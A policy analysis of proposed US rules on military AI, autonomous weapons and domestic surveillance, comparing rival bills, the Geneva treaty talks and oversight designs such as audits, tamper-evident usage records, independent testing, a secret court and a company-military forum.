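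The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would have to ensure the systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The committee also wants a central repository of incidents, modelled on the systems that let pilots report near misses. Staff would have to report cases in which software selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. Over time this could reveal how often Maven is wrong, including mistakes that kill no one. Pentagon staff would handle the reports under the usual classification rules, so the public might never see the figures.

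The nuclear clause, the clearest in the section, would bar the Secretary from using AI "for the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" unless another statute allowed it. It would not stop a model from recommending a launch to a president. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement doesn't bind their successors.

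### Weapons that hunt a class of target

Section 1647 copies the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon but narrows it. A weapon would not count as autonomous merely because it uses "autonomous terminal guidance to acquire and track a target class" that an operator chose before launch. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if its operator chooses only a target class.

The Harpy drone, for example, searches an area for a chosen type of radar signal. Its maker could argue that the operator had designated the class of target and that the drone merely guided itself to a member of that class. "Terminal guidance" usually means steering in the last part of a flight, so hours of circling probably wouldn't qualify, but a missile's search of a few kilometres of road for any tank of a certain model might. Elsewhere in the section, the committee wrote a much narrower exemption, for weapons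 that home in on a target an operator has "individually designated" and that don't have to choose among several. The two passages conflict, and the broader one would defeat much of the review's purpose.

The committee added that nothing in the section should prevent the "rapid development and deployment" of AI in a crisis, conflict or war. This clause is a rule for interpreting the section and doesn't expressly suspend it, but officials who wanted to skip a review during the Iran campaign would surely have cited the clause.

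### The ban on domestic surveillance

On surveillance, the committee's wording at first looks much stronger than OpenAI's contract. It would bar the Secretary from using AI to monitor, track or profile people in the United States, or to collect, query or analyse information about them, "regardless of the origin of the data used". This would cover bought data. It would also cover searches of data the government already holds, which officials have not counted as surveillance, and protect foreign students, whom the contract leaves out.

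Two qualifications undo most of this. The ban on handling information covers only what is "not otherwise permissible under the Constitution", and the whole clause exempts activities "conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". An agency that bought phone locations could therefore cite Executive Order 12333 to defend itself, much as it could under OpenAI's February text. An executive order may not count as a provision of law, but the agency's own lawyers would decide that first, probably in secret.

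The section's scope is also a problem, because the committee limited the requirements to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. A model that writes profiles of Americans for an intelligence file is neither, so the surveillance ban, read literally, would hardly ever apply. The drafters can't have wanted that, and a short amendment would fix it. For now, the headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a broader ban than the text would impose.

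Under section 1647, the Pentagon would have to test weapons of the kind Anthropic refused to support, but it could still build them. The Pentagon would also remain almost as free as it is now to analyse purchased data about Americans.

### The rival bills

Several Democrats introduced their own bills in the weeks around the committee's vote. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text largely follows a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and borrows heavily from one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted the language.

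| Sponsors | What distinguishes the bill |
|---|---|
| Coons and Reed | Basis of the committee's text; less specific than its rivals on domestic surveillance |
| Kelly and Subramanyam | Independent certification before fielding; published testing standards; an office for civilian harm |
| Schiff | Design and safety rules for semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones |
| Gillibrand | A ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons |
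| Slotkin | More specific than the committee's text on domestic surveillance |

The committee took its definition of ultimate human responsibility almost word for word from Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), along with the escape clauses about practicability and system design. It dropped a provision that would have barred the military from fielding a weapon that works without human supervision until the director of operational test and evaluation certified it. That director reports on how well weapons work and doesn't develop them, so the post carries less of a conflict of interest than Michael's. The bill would also have required testers to attack each system with jamming and deception first, and the director to publish testing standards on a public website within 18 months.

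Kelly also wanted classified briefings for Congress twice a year on findings from the incident repository. Section 1647 requires only an annual report on how the Pentagon is administering the rules. Kelly's bill doesn't mention surveillance, so the Arms Control Association's comparison on that point must refer to the other rivals.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would extend design rules to semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person selects the target. If Congress worries about officers who approve a machine's suggestions without checking them, it needs rules for those weapons too. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *S. 4656* (2026) covers the secure and accountable use of AI across the department. It would ban models from choosing nuclear targets, such as cities or missile silos, whereas the committee's text would only ban them from deciding to fire.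 Both bills, and one by Senator Elissa Slotkin, include tighter limits on surveillance, which the committee left out.

### Objections from both directions

Some officials will see section 1647 as one of the barriers to deployment that President Trump's memorandum opposes, though he signed the memorandum five days before the committee voted. The section requires a review before development, realistic testing, and a second review before fielding. An enemy that skips these steps will field its weapons sooner, and they fit badly with Hegseth's 30-day target for new models.

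Congress is also slow to correct its mistakes. If it gets a definition wrong in December, commanders may be bound by it for years, whereas Trump has ordered the Pentagon to review the directive annually. The committee seems to have had some sympathy with this concern, since it described the section as temporary until the technology matures. It also exempted most defences against missiles and drones, so Michael's example of a hypersonic attack doesn't count against the bill. Michael appealed to the democratic process in February, so the Pentagon is in a poor position to object to Congress legislating at all.

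Other critics think the committee conceded too much. The Arms Control Association reads the text as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for "robust guardrails" in the final act. The ban on lethal force repeats the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgment, so a commander who satisfied the directive would satisfy the ban, though the design requirements make the phrase more specific than it has been since 2012. Congress could go much further by requiring a person to approve every attack on people. That requirement would also give force to OpenAI's contract, whose weapons clause applies only where some rule requires human control.

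### Where the act stands

The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The bill includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*), which resembles the Senate repository. The House committee had also included a framework for getting new models into service quickly (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The House would also require updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons (Inside Unmanned Systems, *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*), but this would leave the content of the updates to the Pentagon. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, found the House generally friendlier to industry and the Senate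 more rigid at times.

The full Senate has not debated its committee's bill. A vote to take it up failed on 14 July by 50 to 46, with 60 votes needed. Democrats, who wrote most of the bill's AI rules, opposed it because of the war with Iran and the size of the budget. Kelly had voted against it in committee, objecting to another "blank check" for the Pentagon. The House made agreement harder by attaching an unrelated bill on voter eligibility.

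Leaders of the two committees can still negotiate a joint text and bring it straight to a vote, as they have done in several recent years. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (17 November 2026) called the act's future uncertain and named the budget and Iran as the main obstacles. Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* noted that few working days remained before government funding runs out on 11 December. No joint text was public by 5 December, so people outside the negotiations could not tell whether section 1647 would survive. Since the 1970s, Congress has finished the act an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, which would have been mid-November this year.

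If the defence act doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, both bills lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers and the committees that write the next act. They could start from the Schiff or Slotkin proposals and close the gaps on surveillance. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto anything that passes. The defence act gives Congress more leverage than an ordinary bill because presidents dislike blocking it, though Trump vetoed the 2021 act and Congress overrode him.

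The new majority can oversee the Pentagon without Trump's signature. Legal 500 reports that Democrats have promised intense oversight of its contracting decisions. A committee chair can demand the classified agreements with OpenAI and Google, including the section on oversight that the government blacked out, and can subpoena officials who refuse.

### The talks in Geneva

An American law would not bind Russia or China, which is one reason many governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons. They have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiaries. The best precedent is the convention's 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people, which members adopted before armies had begun to use such lasers.

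The convention holds a review conference every five years, and campaigners had high hopes for the one in November 2026. A group of government experts had drafted "elements for an instrument", meaning possible contents of a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots campaign, asked members to use the draft for a year of formal negotiations on a new protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Seven states, led by Brazil and Austria, proposed opening negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the conference.

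The convention's members agreed only to keep talking until 2028. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. *Liên hợp quốc chưa đạt thỏa thuận kiểm soát “robot sát thủ”* (2026), in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh, quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling the agreement to continue a significant step that fell short of expectations. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for a treaty by 2026.

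Russia argues that the existing laws of war are enough. The United States has long preferred voluntary commitments, and in 2023 it launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. It voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that year, but in late 2025 it voted against one, as Russia did. China says it supports a ban, but its 2022 proposal would forbid only lethal systems that nobody can control or switch off, that kill indiscriminately and that change their own behaviour through learning. Few weapons would meet that definition. The Harpy would be legal, and so would a model that picks targets for drones and has an off switch.

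Supporters could negotiate outside the consensus rule, as opponents of landmines did. The 1997 Ottawa treaty was agreed among willing states, without the United States, Russia or China. The treaty still influenced some outsiders, since American forces used hardly any anti-personnel mines for decades afterwards. But the United States sent some to Ukraine in 2024, and Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have since decided to leave the treaty because they fear Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably restrain countries that face no serious enemy and lose members that came to face one. It may still be worth having, because most governments buy weapons instead of building them, and a manufacturer with fewer customers has less reason to develop a product.

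### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty binds the states that join it. Companies such as OpenAI and Palantir can't join one, and nobody could sue them for breaking it unless a national law applied its terms to them. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to pass such laws, and the United States did so by making it a federal crime for private persons to produce chemical weapons.

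In the United States, the Senate would have to approve a treaty on autonomous weapons by a two-thirds vote. Congress would then usually have to pass legislation before courts could enforce the treaty, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Section 1647 would offer a way around this step, because it requires weapons to comply with applicable treaties. An "any lawful use" contract might also require compliance with a ratified treaty, though an explicit term would be safer.

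Britain works in a similar way. Parliament passed the Landmines Act 1998 to carry out the Ottawa treaty, making it a crime for anyone in the country to make an anti-personnel mine. It has passed no such act on autonomous weapons. In its 2022 policy, the Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", but a minister can rewrite that policy as easily as Hegseth can rewrite the directive.

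Britain's rules on suppliers differ more from the American ones. Its Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, lets the buyer set the terms of a purchase. If the ministry demanded a model for any lawful use and Anthropic refused, Anthropic would lose the contract. The ministry could also exclude a company it judged a threat to national security, and a minister could put the company on a public debarment list. The act doesn't require a hostile motive, so a government could in principle use it against a supplier whose principles it disliked, much as the D.C. Circuit allowed under the American law of 2018.

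But a British buyer has to let a supplier make its case before excluding it. A minister has to give notice of a debarment, and the supplier then has eight working days to ask a court to suspend it before it takes effect. With a British hearing, Anthropic could have answered the Pentagon's reasons before its exclusion instead of in court. A minister determined to exclude it might have done so anyway, since a court can overturn a debarment only for a serious legal mistake.

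## Checking compliance on networks the public cannot see

Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether American forces had used Anthropic's tools in the strike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. He said he did not know, The Intercept reported in September. Anthropic can't see what users type into Claude Gov, and a member of Congress who had written a law against careless targeting would know no more than Amodei did. Whether a company or Congress makes a rule, someone inside the classified network has to notice a breach and have permission to report it.

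Many people could notice a breach: the analyst who typed the request, the officer who acted on the answer, the unit's lawyer, and the contractor's engineers who connected the model to other software. OpenAI's engineers might too, since its February amendment lets them work at combatant commands. But people can report a breach only if they know the rule. OpenAI has published a few clauses of its agreement, and a sergeant who reaches the model through Palantir's software has probably read none of them. A court case hasn't settled what the terms are either. The Intercept sued for only the final, signed documents and received text that wasn't marked as a draft, but the Pentagon later called it one.

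Someone who recognises a breach can't tell a newspaper or a colleague who lacks clearance. They can tell a commander, an inspector general or, by a set procedure, the intelligence committees of Congress. Under a 1998 statute, staff and contractors of the intelligence agencies may take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the committees. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, and the committees received it about three weeks late.

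These channels were built to address lawbreaking, waste and abuse of power. If the Pentagon used a model lawfully but in breach of the supplier's contract, an inspector might reasonably treat it as a commercial dispute.

### Audits by inspectors and committees

An inspector general works inside an agency, investigates it, and reports to both its head and Congress. The inspector's staff have clearances and can demand documents, so they don't have to wait for a whistleblower. To check military use of AI, they could draw a random sample of requests to the models every quarter, interview the users, and compare what they find with the law, Pentagon policy and the supplier's terms. Congress would get the classified report, and the public would get a summary with the number of breaches.

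Audits of this kind have worked on secret programmes. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general examined 77 FBI files containing national security letters, which are demands for phone, bank and similar records without a court order. About a fifth of the files contained possible violations that the FBI had not reported. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told a senator of a dozen cases over ten years in which employees had deliberately misused surveillance, sometimes to spy on their partners. Outsiders could not have found any of this, and the inspectors disclosed it without exposing an operation.

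Audits place little burden on commanders because the auditors arrive afterwards, but the process is slow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) took from January to June 2026 to review one Pentagon office. An audit of that length, started in the first week of the Iran campaign, would have finished long after officers had attacked most of their targets.

The bigger weakness is that the people under audit have power over the auditors. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The Secretary of War can also stop an audit that involves operational plans or intelligence, as long as Congress is told.

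War on the Rocks, a defence policy site, pointed out in the autumn that Congress cannot legally force the executive to follow its requirements and has to rely on funding, oversight or impeachment. It added that the administration had rejected or ignored some of the directions in last year's defence act. The Democratic committee chairs who take over in January will probably ask more questions, but they will still depend on the Pentagon for information.

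### Usage records that the supplier cannot read

Claude Gov recorded risk scores on the government's side of the network, but an auditor can learn little from a score about what the user was doing. A useful record would include the time, the user's role, the model and its version, the request, the answer, and the program that received the answer. The supplier would not be able to read this record, the unit could add entries but not change them, and an auditor would hold the key.

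Existing software can make tampering with a log visible. Each entry has a short fingerprint, a number computed from the entry's own contents and the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone alters or deletes an old entry, every later fingerprint stops matching. The unit sends the auditor the latest fingerprint once a day. This fingerprint contains no secrets, but once it is sent, the unit cannot change anything recorded up to that point without creating a mismatch.

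The nearest precedent is nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts sealed cameras in nuclear plants, and its inspectors can check the seals and review the pictures. Iran showed how a government can defeat this when it began withholding some recordings in 2021 and removed 27 cameras in June 2022. A military that physically controls its network could do the same with its records, but the auditor would at least know that the daily fingerprints had stopped arriving.

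Reading the records is harder than keeping them. In an invented example, a headquarters sends 500 requests a day, or 182,500 a year, and 50 of the year's requests break a rule. An auditor who reads 1,000 at random has a 24% chance of finding at least one of the 50. If the records also mark which answers went to software that controls weapons, and all 50 breaches are among 2,000 marked requests, reading just 100 of those at random gives a 93% chance. Recording where each answer went therefore matters more than the number of auditors.

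Foreign spies would want the records, since they would show what worries an American headquarters. Splitting them between commands and deleting them after a few years would reduce the danger. Some officers would ask the model fewer questions if they expected an auditor to read them. The supplier's records would not cover what happened in the contractor's software, including whether an officer looked at a target before approving it, so the contractor would have to keep records too.

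None of the published terms gives an outside auditor access to records like these, though the blacked-out section of OpenAI's contract might. The Senate committee's draft would require records for lethal weapons and targeting, but not for intelligence work such as profiling people from bought data. In August, OpenAI announced an initiative to support oversight bodies, arguing that AI can act on outdated information faster than people can catch the mistakes. That may be what went wrong at the school in Minab. Helping auditors use AI would be valuable, but it would not give them access to the records.

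### Testing by a body that neither makes nor uses the model

The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model, but the Pentagon is also the customer. An independent body would test each new version of a model for each task and approve it for that task only. A model might qualify to rank vehicles in open country by day but fail at identifying individuals in a city.

Anthropic and the Pentagon could settle part of their dispute by agreeing in advance on how reliable a model must be for fully autonomous weapons, and letting testers whom neither side controls measure its reliability. Anthropic's ban on that use would end if the model passed.

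Congress set up the Pentagon's office for operational testing in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed forces to judge weapons they wanted to buy. The office's director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. In 1985, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after realistic tests went badly, although the Army had already spent about $1.8 billion on it.

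A May 2025 memo from Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Accounts of the office's earlier size differ, perhaps because they count different things. The positions listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 civilian posts before the memo, 30 after it and 45 in January 2026, whereas press reports of the same audit give 126 before the cut.

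The number of weapon programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because of the staff cuts and partly because some programmes had finished testing or been cancelled. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office was watching only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route, and that its staff feared the armed forces might use such routes to avoid testing. The auditors found a risk, but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. According to GAO, the office also lost access to test data for about two months and gave up some of the secure rooms its staff need for classified work.

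Hegseth defends the cuts by arguing that slow testing also harms people. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. A soldier who waits two years for a better drone defence may die in the meantime. This argument is strong for weapons whose faults will mostly hurt their users, who can report them, but weaker when the faults will mostly hurt civilians in another country.

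The public can also no longer read the office's unclassified annual reports. On 30 July the Pentagon moved 25 years of them behind a login that requires a military identity card, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). It said adversaries could use AI to assemble scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The worry is reasonable, because frontier models are good at this. But the law requires the office to publish the reports, as Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) points out, and officials could have removed only the riskiest details. Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have asked Hegseth to explain the decision.

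Testing models by task would add a great deal of work. With four suppliers, a new version from each every quarter, and 20 approved tasks, the testers would face 320 test campaigns a year. At eight person-weeks each, that would take about 56 full-time testers, more than the office's entire civilian staff. Automated tests would cut the work a lot, and most new versions wouldn't need every test, but the office still couldn't do this at its present size.

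Other government bodies test AI models, but none of them fits the job:

- The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is independent of the Pentagon. It tests models under voluntary agreements with companies, and mainly for general dangers such as help with cyberattacks. OpenAI wants Congress to require it to evaluate the most capable models, but for the risks of frontier AI in general and not for military tasks.
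- The NSA runs voluntary tests under an executive order of 2 June on AI and cybersecurity, as Broadband Breakfast reports. Its staff have the clearances, but the NSA belongs to the Pentagon.
- Private auditors will soon check the companies themselves. In September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House, described by Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They have agreed to hire an external auditor for model safety by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor whom OpenAI hires has no right to enter a military network.

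Congress could lend CAISI's engineers, with security clearances, to a testing office with its staff restored. But even good tests would not show whether a model is being used lawfully, because a model that identifies vehicles perfectly will do so for an unlawful attack as well as for a lawful one.

### A court that approves categories of use

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has 11 federal judges who hear the government's requests in secret. For most of its history it mainly considered surveillance of particular people. Since 2008 it has also reviewed, once a year, the rules for collecting foreigners' communications under Section 702 of FISA, without approving each target. The judges normally have 30 days to complete this review. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance of a particular person at once and apply to the court within seven days.

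A similar court for military AI would consider types of use. The Pentagon might ask to use a model to search purchased location data for foreign agents. The judges could refuse, or agree on condition that the model discard Americans' records before anyone sees them. If they agreed, analysts could work within the approved category without asking again.

Critics call the surveillance court a rubber stamp because it refused only about a dozen of roughly 34,000 applications from 1979 to 2012. Supporters answer that judges often make the government change an application before they grant it. A more serious weakness came to light in 2011, when Judge John Bates found that the NSA had been collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year under a programme the court had approved without knowing this. He learned of it because the government told him. The judges have no inspectors of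 their own, so a secret court still needs someone to check the facts.

The design suits surveillance much better than weapons. Judges have long decided what counts as an unreasonable search, but they have almost no experience deciding whether a model can pick targets. American courts have also avoided reviewing military strikes. In 2010 a federal judge dismissed a suit by the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American cleric in Yemen whom the government reportedly planned to kill, partly because the judge thought the question belonged to the elected branches. Some senators suggested a court for drone strikes in 2013, but Congress never created one.

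No court reviews military uses of AI in 2026, and the Senate committee's draft wouldn't create one. The surveillance court doesn't review purchases from data brokers. Congress could change that without creating a new institution by requiring agencies to get the surveillance court's approval before running a model over bulk records that include Americans' data.

### A standing forum and agreed exceptions

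On 2 March OpenAI announced that the Pentagon planned to convene a working group of AI labs, cloud providers and its own policy and operational staff. No account of a meeting appears to have become public by early December. The group may well have met without announcing it, since it discusses secret work, but it has given the public no reason for confidence.

Such meetings can easily lapse. The Pentagon's older Responsible AI Working Council, which brings together officials from across the department, didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because staff had other priorities. The council still has no charter setting out its duties and how often it meets. The Vanguard USA's *GAO* reports that auditors warned it could lapse again without one. Officials from four parts of the department said they had faced problems during the gap that more collaboration could have eased. The Pentagon agreed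 to write a charter.

A forum would be most useful for agreeing on exceptions before anyone needs them. Emil Michael's objection to Anthropic was that officers might have to call a company during an attack, and an agreed procedure could remove that need. The two sides would list standing exceptions, such as missile defence. In an unforeseen emergency, a named senior officer could make an exception alone and tell a cleared representative of the company within, say, three days. The company couldn't block the use, but it could object at the forum and leave if the exceptions became routine. It would also learn more about how the military used its model than Anthropic ever did.

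American airlines have worked under a similar arrangement since the early 1950s. Members of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet promise in peacetime to carry troops and cargo in a crisis, in return for government business. When the military calls on them, they have 24 to 48 hours to provide the aircraft. The military did this in 1990 for the Gulf War, in 2003 for Iraq and in 2021 for the evacuation of Kabul, each time under terms already agreed. The comparison is imperfect because the military was asking the airlines for more of what they already did, but it would be asking an AI company for something the company had ruled out.

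Parts of a forum already exist on paper. The 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI provide for briefings in both directions and for tabletop exercises, in which companies and officers play through an imagined crisis and could rehearse exceptions. The White House can also gather the companies, Anthropic included. On 3 December it met the signers of its accord and set dates for several of the commitments. In August, though, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the White House's work with companies on secret safety measures, which lawmakers criticised as "ad-hoc".

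Competitors who jointly decide which uses to refuse may also break antitrust law. The Defense Production Act lets the government shield some voluntary agreements between companies, but only while Congress keeps renewing the Act. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. Civilians whom a model might misidentify and citizens whose data it might analyse would have no representative in the group unless Congress gave them one.

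### Several suppliers and an agreed way out

A company's refusal matters less if the Pentagon has other suppliers. The Pentagon has signed agreements for its classified networks with eight companies, which CDO Magazine's *War Department Partners With Leading AI Firms to Expand Military AI Capabilities* (2026) lists as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Pentagon says it wants to avoid depending on one supplier, according to ITnews' *Пентагон будет внедрять ИИ в военные сети*. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the unclassified GenAI.mil portal on 31 August, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

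Several of these eight companies mainly supply chips or cloud computing. For frontier models, the Pentagon relies chiefly on OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI. If each of the three had a 20% chance of refusing some use, and they decided independently, the chance that all three would refuse would be 0.8%. But they wouldn't decide independently, because OpenAI's public red lines include both of Anthropic's, and employees at rival labs read the same news and sign the same letters. They might all refuse the same uses, most likely the ones that alarm people most.

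Leaving a supplier also takes time, and how long depends on what the model was used for. After Trump's order in February, the federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately and the Treasury removed it within a week, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon took about seven months. An exit clause, agreed while both sides are still on good terms, could require nine months' notice, fix the price of support during the change, and let the government keep using the last tested version until the change is complete. In return, the government could promise not to treat a company that uses the clause as a security risk.

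A clause requiring nine months of continued service would be easier to honour for a model like Claude Gov, whose deployed copies can't change and run without the company. OpenAI runs its own safety filters around its models, so it would have to keep operating the service after deciding it wanted no part in it. Some employees would find that intolerable, and a company that had discovered a serious breach would want to leave sooner. The Pentagon would not let a supplier leave overnight during a war. A workable compromise would be to stop the disputed use at once and continue everything else, but the company would need an auditor to confirm that the use had stopped.

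An exit clause reduces the harm from misjudging the other side, but it doesn't detect breaches. Such a clause could have helped in February, when Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms.

### One request, followed through

An analyst might ask a model to rank 400 vehicles that drones have detected in a district and send the top ten to the software that controls armed drones. If an officer approves each target before the drones fire, the weapons are semi-autonomous. If the drones attack the ten vehicles without that approval, the weapons are autonomous. Anthropic's ban would forbid this use, but OpenAI's contract might not.

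Much of the checking would happen weeks earlier. Independent testers would give the model similar batches of vehicles and count its mistakes. If 92% of its top choices were lawful targets, a list of ten would contain at least one mistake 57% of the time. The testers would presumably approve the ranking but not the direct link to the drones, so the contractor would not have permission to build that link. The forum would have told officers in advance whether the supplier's ban covered the request. A court would probably never hear of the case, since the vehicles are abroad and it does not involve surveillance of Americans.

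On the day of the attack, only an officer checking the ten vehicles could stop it, not an outsider. At two minutes per vehicle, the check would take 20 minutes. If the contractor had built the direct link without permission, the usage records would show the list going to the drones with no approval in between. An auditor could find this only after the drones had fired. Searching for that exact pattern could reveal it within days, but waiting for a yearly review might take months.

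| Design | Who sees the request | Who can stop it | How long it takes | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Inspectors, if it falls in their sample | Nobody on the day; Congress or the Secretary can end the practice | Months | A secret report and perhaps a public summary |
| Usage records | The auditor who holds the key | Nobody on the day | Written at once, read days or months later | The request, the ranking, the model version and where the list went |
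| Independent testing | Testers see similar requests, never this one | Testers, by refusing to approve the direct link | Weeks beforehand, no delay on the day | Error rates for this task |
| Court | Nobody, unless Congress extends its powers to targeting | Judges, by refusing the whole category | Up to 30 days beforehand; afterwards in an emergency | A secret ruling |
| Standing forum | The company's cleared representative, if an officer makes an exception | Nobody on the day; the company may leave later | No delay; notice within three days | The agreed rule and a note of the exception |

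### The designs compared

The scores below run from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). They are rough judgements that assume Congress has set up and funded each design properly, which it has not done for any of them in 2026.

| Design | Operational certainty | Respect for company limits | Moral safeguards | Grounds for public trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 5: auditors come afterwards and block nothing | 3: works if inspectors may check contract terms as well as laws | 3: can identify who approved a bad strike, but too late for the victims | 4: past audits exposed secret abuses, though a president can dismiss the inspector |
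| Usage records | 4: never delay a request, but would be valuable to spies | 4: reveal a crossed limit without showing the company any secrets | 3: make it hard to hide that nobody reviewed a target | 2: the public can't read them and has to trust the auditor |
| Independent testing | 4: officers know the error rates, but get new models later | 2: helps with limits based on reliability, not with those based on conscience | 4: keeps unreliable models away from civilians, whatever the contract permits | 3: persuasive if the results are public, and the Pentagon has withdrawn its reports |
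| Court | 2: a new kind of use could wait weeks, except in an emergency | 2: judges would apply the law, not a supplier's terms | 3: strong on surveillance, weak on weapons | 3: independent judges, but they hear mostly the government's side, in secret |
| Standing forum | 4: officers know the exceptions beforehand and call nobody | 4: companies negotiate the limits and hear about exceptions | 2: nobody speaks for the people under attack | 1: buyers and sellers meet in private |
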